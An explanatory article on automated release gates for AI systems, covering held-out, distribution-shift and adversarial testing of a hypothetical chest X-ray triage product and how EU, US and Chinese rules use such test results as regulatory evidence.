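# Accuracy, adversarial and distribution-shift tests as release gates for AI systems, and their use as evidence for regulators

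## What a release gate is and what it tests

A release gate is an automatic check that keeps a new version of an AI system out of use unless it meets a written pass rule. The rule specifies a measurement, such as the share of X-rays showing disease that the software detects, and the result it must reach. Software companies have long run automatic tests before each release, and gates for AI systems grew out of that practice. But an AI system learns its behaviour from data, so its developers cannot tell from the code how often it will be right. They have to measure this on ordinary cases, under changed conditions, and on inputs built to make the system fail. Regulators, auditors and buyers also want proof that a system performs as its maker declares, and the maker can show them the gate's test records.

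### From a change to a deployed system

A pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a system. Programmers call the testing part continuous integration. Each time a developer submits a change, the pipeline rebuilds the software, runs a fixed set of tests and returns a pass or fail. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first such system for machine learning.

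When a system includes a learned model, the release pipeline has to track more than application code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats a release as three coupled parts whose versions must match: the application code, the programs that prepare the data, and the model itself. Retraining on new data can change the system even if the code stays the same. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, describes a pipeline that may start on a schedule, when new data arrive, when performance drops, or when the incoming data begin to look different. The pipeline extracts and prepares the data, trains a model, and evaluates it on cases not used in training. The model goes into service only after a further step, which the guide calls model validation.

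The gate sits at that validation step. By then the new version, called the candidate, is complete, and the current release is still in use. Google Cloud recommends comparing the two versions' scores and checking that the candidate performs consistently across segments of the data. A segment of the test set that gets its own score, such as one hospital or one group of patients, is called a slice.

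Tests that run outside the deployment pipeline are easier to bypass, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that insufficiently verified models may then reach users. It describes several projects that build the checks into the pipeline to prevent this. A gate can have more than two outcomes. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a gate that deploys the candidate, blocks it, or calls for manual review if the tests are inconclusive or cover too little. Because tests on stored data cannot fully predict behaviour in use, teams often introduce a candidate gradually even after it passes, either through a shadow deployment, where it processes live inputs but nobody sees its outputs, or through a canary release, where it handles a small fraction of the traffic first.

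### Tests that estimate a rate

An ordinary software test has a known right answer. If a program should move urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's reading list, a programmer can mark one image as urgent and check that it moves to the top. A single failure reveals a bug. AI systems also contain plenty of ordinary code that needs these tests, and ISO (2025) has published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on applying existing software-testing standards to AI systems.

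The learned part of the system needs a different kind of test. Suppose a hypothetical product reads chest X-rays and flags those showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air gathers between the lung and the chest wall), so that a radiologist looks at them first. The maker declares in the instructions for use that the software finds 90% of cases. The test set holds 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, 400 from scanner A and 100 from scanner B. The current release flags 460 of the 500 (92%), and the candidate release flags 465 (93%).

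The candidate misses 35 of the 500 collapsed lungs. Treating each miss as a bug that blocks the release would make little sense, because radiologists miss some too. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) cites studies in which radiologists found 83% to 86% on average. A pass rule for a learned model therefore has to concern a rate, which here is the sensitivity, the share of real cases that the software finds. A real pass rule would also limit false alarms on X-rays without a collapsed lung, since software that flagged every X-ray would find all 500 cases.

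The 93% figure is exact for these 500 images, but they are only a sample standing in for the X-rays of the hospital's future patients, and another 500 would give a somewhat different result. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in its publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy, as ExecutiveGov summarizes it, is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions. Renggli and colleagues call continuous integration for machine learning "inherently probabilistic" because a test on a sample can only estimate this broader performance. Their example rules require a new model to be at least 1% more accurate than the old one, or to change at most 10% of its predictions, and each rule has a stated tolerance for error.

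Such an estimate can be imprecise even for a product in commercial use. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, measured a sensitivity of 90% for collapsed lung in software already on the European market. Only 21 of the 940 patients in the study had a collapsed lung visible on the X-ray. The software found 19 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 97%.

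The X-ray software always returns the same result for the same image, so chance affects its test results only through the choice of images. Systems built on language models can give different results for the same input. For these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum success rate of 80% if the task should succeed 90% of the time, or 100% if safety depends on it.

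### Ordinary cases, changed conditions and deliberate attack

**Held-out tests** measure how often the system is right on ordinary cases. Developers keep these labelled cases out of training and tuning and use them only to measure performance. Taylor and colleagues split 13,292 X-rays, using 70% to train 7,475 models, 15% to choose two of them, and the remaining 15% to test those two. Without the last portion, they would have had to test the two models on the same images they had used to choose them.

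The score depends heavily on which cases the test counts as ordinary. One of the two models found 80% of moderate and large collapses, but 45% once the test included small ones, which were not in its training data. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) reported a similar spread for a commercial product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, on patients lying down. It found 97.4% of large collapses, 44.9% of small ones and 61.0% overall. The same product would have scored much higher overall on a test set with mostly large collapses.

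**Distribution-shift tests** measure whether the held-out result survives a change of conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use, such as X-rays from another hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. One classifier found 42% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, at the NIH but only one of 121 cases at Stanford. Few hospitals would accept a sensitivity of 42%, but even with a minimum set just below that level, the classifier would have passed at the NIH and failed by a wide margin at Stanford.

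The classifier could still distinguish X-rays with edema from those without. Given one of each from Stanford, it scored the one with edema higher more than 82% of the time. Such a classifier flags an image when the score passes a threshold, and the threshold that worked on the NIH images did not work on Stanford's. The NIH's labels also came from text-mining of radiology reports, while Stanford's came from a consensus of radiologists, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fall to one in 121. The problem is not limited to one model design. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), every model architecture did well on internal tests and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

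One cause is a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that established algorithms relied on tubes so heavily that in some subgroups they could not tell a collapsed lung from a healthy one at all. A held-out set full of treated patients would hide this fault, but triage software is most needed for finding untreated patients. The fault is avoidable. Nakamura and colleagues found that tubes were about as common among the collapses that CXR-AID detected as among those it missed.

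Changing only the scanner, a much smaller change than moving to a new hospital, can matter too. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) treats a new scanner as a shift in its own right, with chest X-ray models trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another. The invented test set allows the same kind of comparison because it is split between scanners A and B.

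**Adversarial tests** measure how well a system performs on inputs deliberately chosen or altered to make it fail. Each test assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays to mislead classifiers for atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung loses its air. On the altered images, the classifiers did about as well as guessing, or worse, while clinicians read 95.9% of the images as they had before. Pal and colleagues had full access to the classifiers and kept the alterations that worked, so the result shows how much damage an attack can do but not how likely one is.

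In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test on the same models. They compared standard training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to fool it. The results below are for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. The corruptions included blur, noise and contrast changes, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

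| Training method | Held-out images | Corrupted images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |

The last column estimates robust accuracy, the share of cases still handled correctly under the worst alteration the threat model allows. Only the standard model passes if the gate requires 80% on held-out images, and only the adversarially trained model passes if it requires 50% under attack. The adversarially trained model also did better under attack than on corrupted images, presumably because blur or a change of contrast can change pixel values by much more than four levels. By contrast, on a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia, a model trained to rely only on patterns that people cannot recognise scored 81.62% on held-out images and still did well on corrupted ones, but got almost every image wrong under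 attack.

The images were only 32 pixels square and the corruptions were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a hospital product would perform. They still make it hard to justify substituting one test suite for another. Training for one property also does not reliably improve the other. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows for simplified models that training on attacked inputs can strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on misleading cues. The effect depends on how closely the cues track the right answer in the training data and how easy they are to learn.

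### Deciding on a release and convincing an outsider

The development team uses a gate run to decide whether the candidate should replace the current release. A regulator, an auditor or a hospital may use the same run as evidence that the system performs as declared, which the law sometimes requires the maker to show. A result can be good enough for one of these uses and not the other. Suppose the maker has declared that the system finds 90% of collapsed lungs. A candidate that finds 88% falls short of that figure, even though it is a sensible replacement for a release that finds 86%. A candidate that finds 91% supports the declaration, but the team may well reject it if the current release finds 92%.

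The team and an outsider also need different information. The team knows which model it tested and where the images came from, and it can return to the previous version if the decision turns out badly. Google Cloud recommends storing the versions, times, parameters and scores of every pipeline run, which is most of what a team needs to compare models and trace errors. An outsider has to use the evidence record (the stored account of the gate run) to establish that the score belongs to the version on sale and that nobody has changed it since.

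*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) tested how well different gates protect that link against nine faults and manipulations, including presenting results from an earlier version and editing a record after the fact. A gate that releases the candidate whenever all scheduled tests have passed, which the paper describes as common practice, stopped one of the nine. A gate that also required a signed, passing record for every mandatory test stopped three. The paper's own design also checks who signed each record, for which version and under which policy, and stopped eight. All the gates let through a test result that depended on an undeclared input. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla chose the scenarios themselves, so the counts are better for ranking the designs than for predicting how much misconduct each would catch.

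A test can be perfectly documented and still be weak, for example if it uses images that the developers had already used for training. Renggli and colleagues therefore distinguish the people who supply the test set from the people who build the models, although they accept that in practice one team may do both. NIST goes further in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, which scores models on data that their developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the aim is to keep test data out of training data, where it would inflate the scores.

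For the X-ray software, the team makes its decision by comparing 465 with 460, while the declaration is based on comparing 465 out of 500 with 90%. A hospital considering the declaration would also want to know who collected the 500 images, whether anyone had used them for training, and whether its own X-rays come from scanner A, scanner B or another machine.

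## What regulators require tests to show

The maker of the X-ray software declares that the software finds 90% of collapsed lungs. Markets differ in what the maker has to prove before selling the software, and again before each new version. European Union law requires the maker to test against thresholds fixed beforehand, but lets the maker choose them. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can agree with the regulator on the tests and acceptance criteria for future versions before making any changes. China has published numerical pass rates for generative AI, though its tests mainly concern whether a service produces unlawful or offensive content.

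### Testing under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has its most detailed rules for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. One of these is the law on medical devices, which would cover the X-ray software. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

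Article 9, on risk management, contains the Act's most direct rules on testing. Paragraph 6 requires providers to test their systems to find the best measures against risks and to ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and meet the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 7 allows tests under real-world conditions. Paragraph 8 requires testing before a system goes on the market, and during development where appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

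"Prior defined" means that the team cannot choose the threshold after seeing the result. If the team saw that the candidate finds 93% of collapsed lungs and only then set the minimum at 92%, the candidate could not have failed. A release gate helps because the pass rule is in the pipeline before the test runs, and the version history shows when anyone changed it.

The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. The term could mean just a required rate, such as 90% sensitivity, or it could also include a stated confidence that the true rate is that high. On a small test set, a system can pass under the first reading and fail under the second. The commercial product that Basar and colleagues studied found 19 of 21 collapsed lungs, or 90.5%. That meets a 90% threshold under the first reading but falls well short under the second, because the lower end of the confidence interval was 71%.

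The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, each later release of the X-ray software must reach the declared 90%, or the maker must change the declaration. A candidate that finds 88% would not automatically break the law, but the maker would have to declare the lower figure and defend it as appropriate.

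Paragraph 4 of the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, so resilience can come from the design around a model as well as the model itself. Distribution-shift tests fit most naturally under this paragraph, since a new scanner, for example, changes the environment, although the Act does not use the term. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system as new inputs.

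Paragraph 5 concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties. The provider's defences must cover, "where appropriate", manipulated training data and adversarial examples. Adversarial tests are the obvious way to check the defences against adversarial examples. The words "where appropriate" let a provider argue that a particular attack is irrelevant to its product, for instance because nobody outside the hospital can alter an X-ray before the software reads it.

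Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. The system must cover the tests the provider runs before, during and after development, how often it runs them, and how it manages modifications. This is the closest the Act comes to describing a release pipeline. None of these articles contains a performance figure or requires an automated gate. A provider may run its tests by hand and have a manager approve each release, as long as it follows its own procedures and can document the results.

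There is also a part of the job that a gate cannot do. The 2025 draft of the European standard on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements. Validation also asks whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A gate can verify that the X-ray software finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs on the test set. Whether 90% is enough for software that decides which patient a radiologist sees first is a matter for validation, and people have to settle it before anyone writes the rule. (Engineers often use "validation" for any test of a trained model, as Google Cloud does in its guide, so a pipeline step with that name may only perform verification.)

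Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, makes a similar distinction. An assessor can answer some of its items with yes or no, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A pipeline can produce nearly everything these items require. Other items need judgement, including whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios.

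### When a new release needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a team that releases a new version every month must repeat the assessment whenever a release is a "substantial modification", even if the modified system only goes to customers who already use it.

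Under the Act, a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's draft repeats this definition almost unchanged. If the maker of the X-ray software extends it to cover fluid around the lungs, and the initial assessment did not provide for this, the intended purpose has changed and the maker needs a new assessment, however well the software scores on tests.

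Retraining the model that finds collapsed lungs is a harder case. The intended purpose stays the same, so the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change affects compliance. "Affects" could mean that the system no longer complies, or only that its compliance is now uncertain and must be checked again. On the first reading, a release test in which the retrained model finds 93% of collapsed lungs, against a declared 90%, is good evidence that no new assessment is due. On the second, almost any retraining that the provider had not planned could trigger one, since a retrained model may behave differently on any image.

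Providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after they enter the market, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The X-ray software does not quite fit this exemption, because its model changes only when the maker retrains it. But the general definition also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. A maker that wants to retrain regularly therefore has good reason to describe the retraining, the tests and the pass rule in its first application, whichever provision it later relies on. The Act gives little detail on what such a plan should contain. The American rules, described below, are much more specific.

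### Later dates and unfinished standards

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by amending the Act. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The X-ray software would come under the later date, but in the meantime it still has to satisfy the EU's medical-device law.

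One reason for the postponement was that the harmonised standards for the AI Act were late. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow it, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, those that do are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission first asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the new one the Commission set for August 2025.

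In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

So far the effort has produced one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. EN 18286 can therefore help a provider show that it has proper procedures for testing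 and managing changes, but not that the X-ray software is accurate enough.

The standards on accuracy and robustness are less advanced. In May 2025 a single draft covered both, as Part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework", according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In July 2026 a list of the main drafts in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, had parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026 DIN opened accuracy as Part 4 (prEN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5), where "pr" marks a draft. Despite the new start date, the drafters may be reusing text from the earlier version.

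| What the provider has to address | Article of the AI Act | European standard | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management, including thresholds fixed before testing | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and its declared level | 15(1) and 15(3) | prEN 18229-4 | Project opened in August 2026 |
| Errors, faults and inconsistencies | 15(4) | prEN 18229-5 | Project opened in August 2026 |
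| Attacks, including adversarial examples | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Test procedures and management of changes | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |

Makers of image-reading software may also find prEN 18281 useful. Portail Qualité lists it as a draft on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for citation. The formal request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it if the accuracy and robustness standards take much longer.

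In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the work of the standards organisations more transparent. This matters for testing because these organisations are supposed to supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out.

### Who decides what is appropriate

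Lawyers and engineers have both complained that Article 15 is too vague to test against. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck examine the mismatch between the legal and technical terms. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" both for performance under natural changes and for resistance to attack. The Act covers natural changes under robustness in paragraph 4 and attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A provider that reports only robust accuracy would therefore address paragraph 5 but leave paragraph 4 largely unaddressed.

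Requiring "appropriate" accuracy is a problem because a provider has to make several choices before it can measure accuracy, and each choice favours some people over others.

Testing starts with the choice of metric. In Basar and colleagues' study, 21 of 940 patients had a collapsed lung. Software that never flagged anyone would have been right about the other 919, an accuracy of 97.8%, but useless. The European Commission's instructions to the standards organisations, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), allow for this by defining accuracy as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed, and treating "statistical accuracy" as only one of several possible metrics.

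If the provider uses more than one metric, it has to balance them. If the maker of the X-ray software lowered the score at which the software flags an image, the software would find more collapsed lungs but also raise more false alarms, and patients with other urgent conditions would wait longer. The test data do not determine how many false alarms are acceptable for one extra detection.

The provider also decides which cases represent normal use. For example, the maker of the product that Nakamura and colleagues tested could truthfully declare its result for large collapses, small ones or all collapses, and each result would give a hospital a different idea of the product. Article 10 of the Act limits this choice by requiring test data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but it still leaves the provider some choice.

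A minimum threshold of 85% for the software could seem reasonable, since it falls within the range that Taylor and colleagues cite for radiologists, but it could also seem too low, since the current release already finds 92%.

There is nevertheless a good case for leaving a minimum figure out of the statute. The same article applies to software that reads X-rays, sorts job applications and helps to control power grids, and no single figure could suit them all. EU product law has long set "essential requirements", which CEN-CENELEC defines as results to be attained or hazards to be dealt with, and left the technical solutions to standards and manufacturers. A figure in the statute would also become outdated. If Parliament had fixed a minimum when the best models found 80% of collapsed lungs, it might now protect products that everyone considers obsolete. The Act instead measures compliance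 against the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the European Commission describes as accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research.

An open term can also be made more precise without fixing a number. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate risk mitigation, with stricter controls for more serious risks. Under such an approach, the X-ray software would need a higher sensitivity if radiologists no longer looked at unflagged images the same day, because a missed collapse would then do more harm.

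The argument for openness depends on someone later supplying the detail, and the drafts so far give little sign that anyone will. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that accompanies Article 9, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The planned standard on accuracy will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu. The Commission's request allows metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", so the standards could still set minimum figures for some products. Unless the drafters use that option, most providers will choose the threshold for their own release gate.

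The duty to declare accuracy is the most useful part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act for outsiders. A hospital cannot easily prove that a declared accuracy of 90% is inappropriate for X-ray software, but it can test whether the software reaches 90% on its own X-rays. The duty does little against a provider that declares a low figure or chooses a flattering metric. Someone with authority has to question those choices, and in many cases nobody outside the company does so before launch, because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. However, EU law requires an independent body to assess medical devices like the X-ray software.

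### Agreeing the tests with the FDA in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software product by product. A maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining slow and expensive. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

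The FDA sets out its expectations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. For the X-ray software, the process works as follows.

1. The maker describes each planned modification. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The maker of the X-ray software could instead propose to retrain the same model on additional images from scanner B, in order to raise its sensitivity for collapsed lungs. It also states whether the update will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modified device has to keep its intended use.
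2. The maker writes a modification protocol for these changes. It covers how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update to users. The part on evaluation specifies the test data, metrics, statistical methods and acceptance criteria. One criterion might be that sensitivity must remain above 90% by a stated statistical test, and another might limit false alarms. The tests also have to cover functions that the maker did not mean to change, since retraining can disturb them.
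3. The maker assesses the impact of the plan. It compares the device with and without each modification, sets out the benefits and risks, and considers how several modifications might act together. More images from scanner B could, for example, make the model worse on scanner A.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. It can object to a criterion or ask for a narrower set of changes. The plan takes effect only if the FDA authorises it along with the device.
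5. The maker later trains a candidate and runs the agreed tests. If the candidate meets all the criteria, the maker documents the results in its quality system and releases the update, telling users what has changed as the plan requires.
6. If the candidate fails a criterion, the maker records the failure and does not implement the modification. It cannot lower the criterion to let the candidate through, because the FDA authorised the plan with the original one. A significant change to the plan itself, or to the device beyond what the plan covers, generally needs a new submission.

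The last two steps function as a release gate, although the guidance does not call them one. It does not require the maker to automate them, but a pipeline could run the protocol and block a candidate that fails. Such a gate would enforce a rule that the regulator has already examined. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider that assesses its own system may have a gate that no outsider reviews before the system enters the market.

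The FDA accepted predetermined change control plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software from Caption Health that helps users capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The agency highlighted the product in its January 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, partly because Caption Health had used a change control plan for future modifications.

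The FDA has no general numerical minimum for AI devices, so the quality of the criteria in an authorised plan depends on what the maker proposes and how closely the reviewers examine it. After authorisation, the maker runs the tests itself. The FDA can inspect the records, but it does not normally see the results for each update before the update affects patients. A plan can also become outdated if hospitals start to use the software on different patients. The agreed test set may no longer resemble those patients, so an update could meet every criterion and still be unsuitable for them.

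### Fixed pass rates in a Chinese standard

China has gone furthest in setting numerical criteria. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself. But it has practical force because Chinese rules require generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, and the standard describes what to assess.

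The national standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It requires providers to prepare three banks of test questions. Providers use the first to check whether generated content is acceptable. The second contains questions the service should refuse to answer, and the third contains harmless questions, some on sensitive subjects, that it should not refuse. The table gives the figures from TC260-003.

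| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum number drawn for a test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A service that draws the minimum number of questions therefore needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the second test and at most 15 of the 300 in the third. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test but fail the third. TC260-003 also calls for providers to repeat the security assessment after important updates to the model.

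Accuracy is a small part of these requirements. The question bank for generated content has to cover 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting the overthrow of the state, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve concern commercial misconduct and infringements of other people's rights, including their privacy. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable content, and they are aimed at services with special safety needs, such as medical information. Each of these two needs at least 20 questions, so as few as 2% of the questions in a bank of 2,000 could test whether answers are correct. A high pass rate is therefore evidence that a service avoids forbidden content, but it is little evidence that people should rely on its answers.

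Fixed pass rates are easy to check, and a provider cannot lower them to suit a weak model. But providers write their own questions within these rules, so two services that both score 92% may have taken tests of very different difficulty. A service can also pass overall while failing completely on one subject. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 2,000 contains exactly 50 on one of them, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25. A service could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still pass if it made no more than 75 mistakes on the other 975.

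## Setting the pass rule and the number of test cases

A pass rule combines a metric, a threshold and a statistical test. The maker of the X-ray software has to choose all three before it tests a candidate. A result of 465 detections out of 500 passes some reasonable rules and fails others.

### The metric and the harm each error causes

Overall accuracy counts a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm equally. Sensitivity reflects only the misses, and specificity (the share of X-rays without a collapse that the software leaves unflagged) reflects only the false alarms.

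Suppose the candidate detects 93% of collapsed lungs at its current setting and raises a false alarm on 5% of other X-rays, while a more cautious setting would detect 95% but raise false alarms on 10%. In Basar and colleagues' study, about 2.2% of patients had a collapsed lung. At that rate, the cautious setting would detect four or five more collapsed lungs per 10,000 patients and raise about 490 more false alarms. It is the better setting only if missing a collapsed lung is more than about 110 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

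Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss building such a judgement into the metric by multiplying one type of error by a factor. They point out that any such factor assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But a maker that reports overall accuracy instead has in effect chosen a factor of 1. Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity also involve a trade-off, but an outsider can at least see it, which isn't possible with a single combined score.

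The metric must also suit the test set. If 2.2% of patients have a collapsed lung, a maker would need X-rays from more than 22,000 consecutive patients to collect 500 positive cases, so makers usually enrich the test set with extra ones. The test set for BriefCase, a triage product listed in *From X-Rays to AI*, had 139 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 480 without. BriefCase reached a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%, so about three-quarters of its flags on this test set were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one flag in five would be correct in a population where 2.2% of patients have a collapsed lung. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore safer metrics for a gate with an enriched test set, as long as the added cases resemble those in ordinary use.

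### The threshold

A maker usually sets the threshold relative to a benchmark, such as doctors' performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the choice between the average doctor and the best one as the benchmark depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups for skin cancer should do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be acceptable.

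Makers of similar products have chosen different thresholds. According to a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy for medical-device software, the maker of EFAI PNXXR, which finds collapsed lungs, told the FDA that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The product easily met this on 800 X-rays, with a sensitivity of 97% and a lower end of 94%. Innolitics also summarises an FDA filing for another product, for which the minimum was 85%. Its sensitivity for collapsed lungs was 88.9%, with a lower end of 85.6%, so it passed but would have failed with a minimum of 90%.

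An outside body can also set the target. WHO (2025) publishes target product profiles, which set out the main requirements that developers of new tuberculosis screening tests should consider. It updated them in August 2025, after advances that included AI software for reading chest X-rays. Adopting such a target is still the maker's choice, but it leaves the maker less freedom to pick a figure that its product already meets.

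### The confidence level and the number of cases

An absolute rule compares the candidate with a fixed minimum. Suppose the maker wants evidence that the true sensitivity is at least the declared 90%. It can calculate a lower confidence bound, the lowest true sensitivity still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the true sensitivity at which the probability of 465 or more detections out of 500 is 5%. Here it is about 90.8%, so the candidate passes. If the candidate had detected 93 out of 100, the measured sensitivity would still be 93%, but the bound would be about 87% and the candidate would fail.

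With 500 cases, the rule requires at least 462 detections. The current release detected 460, so it would narrowly fail, with a bound of 0.897. At this confidence level, that is not quite enough evidence that its true sensitivity is at least 90%, but it does not show that the true sensitivity is below 90%.

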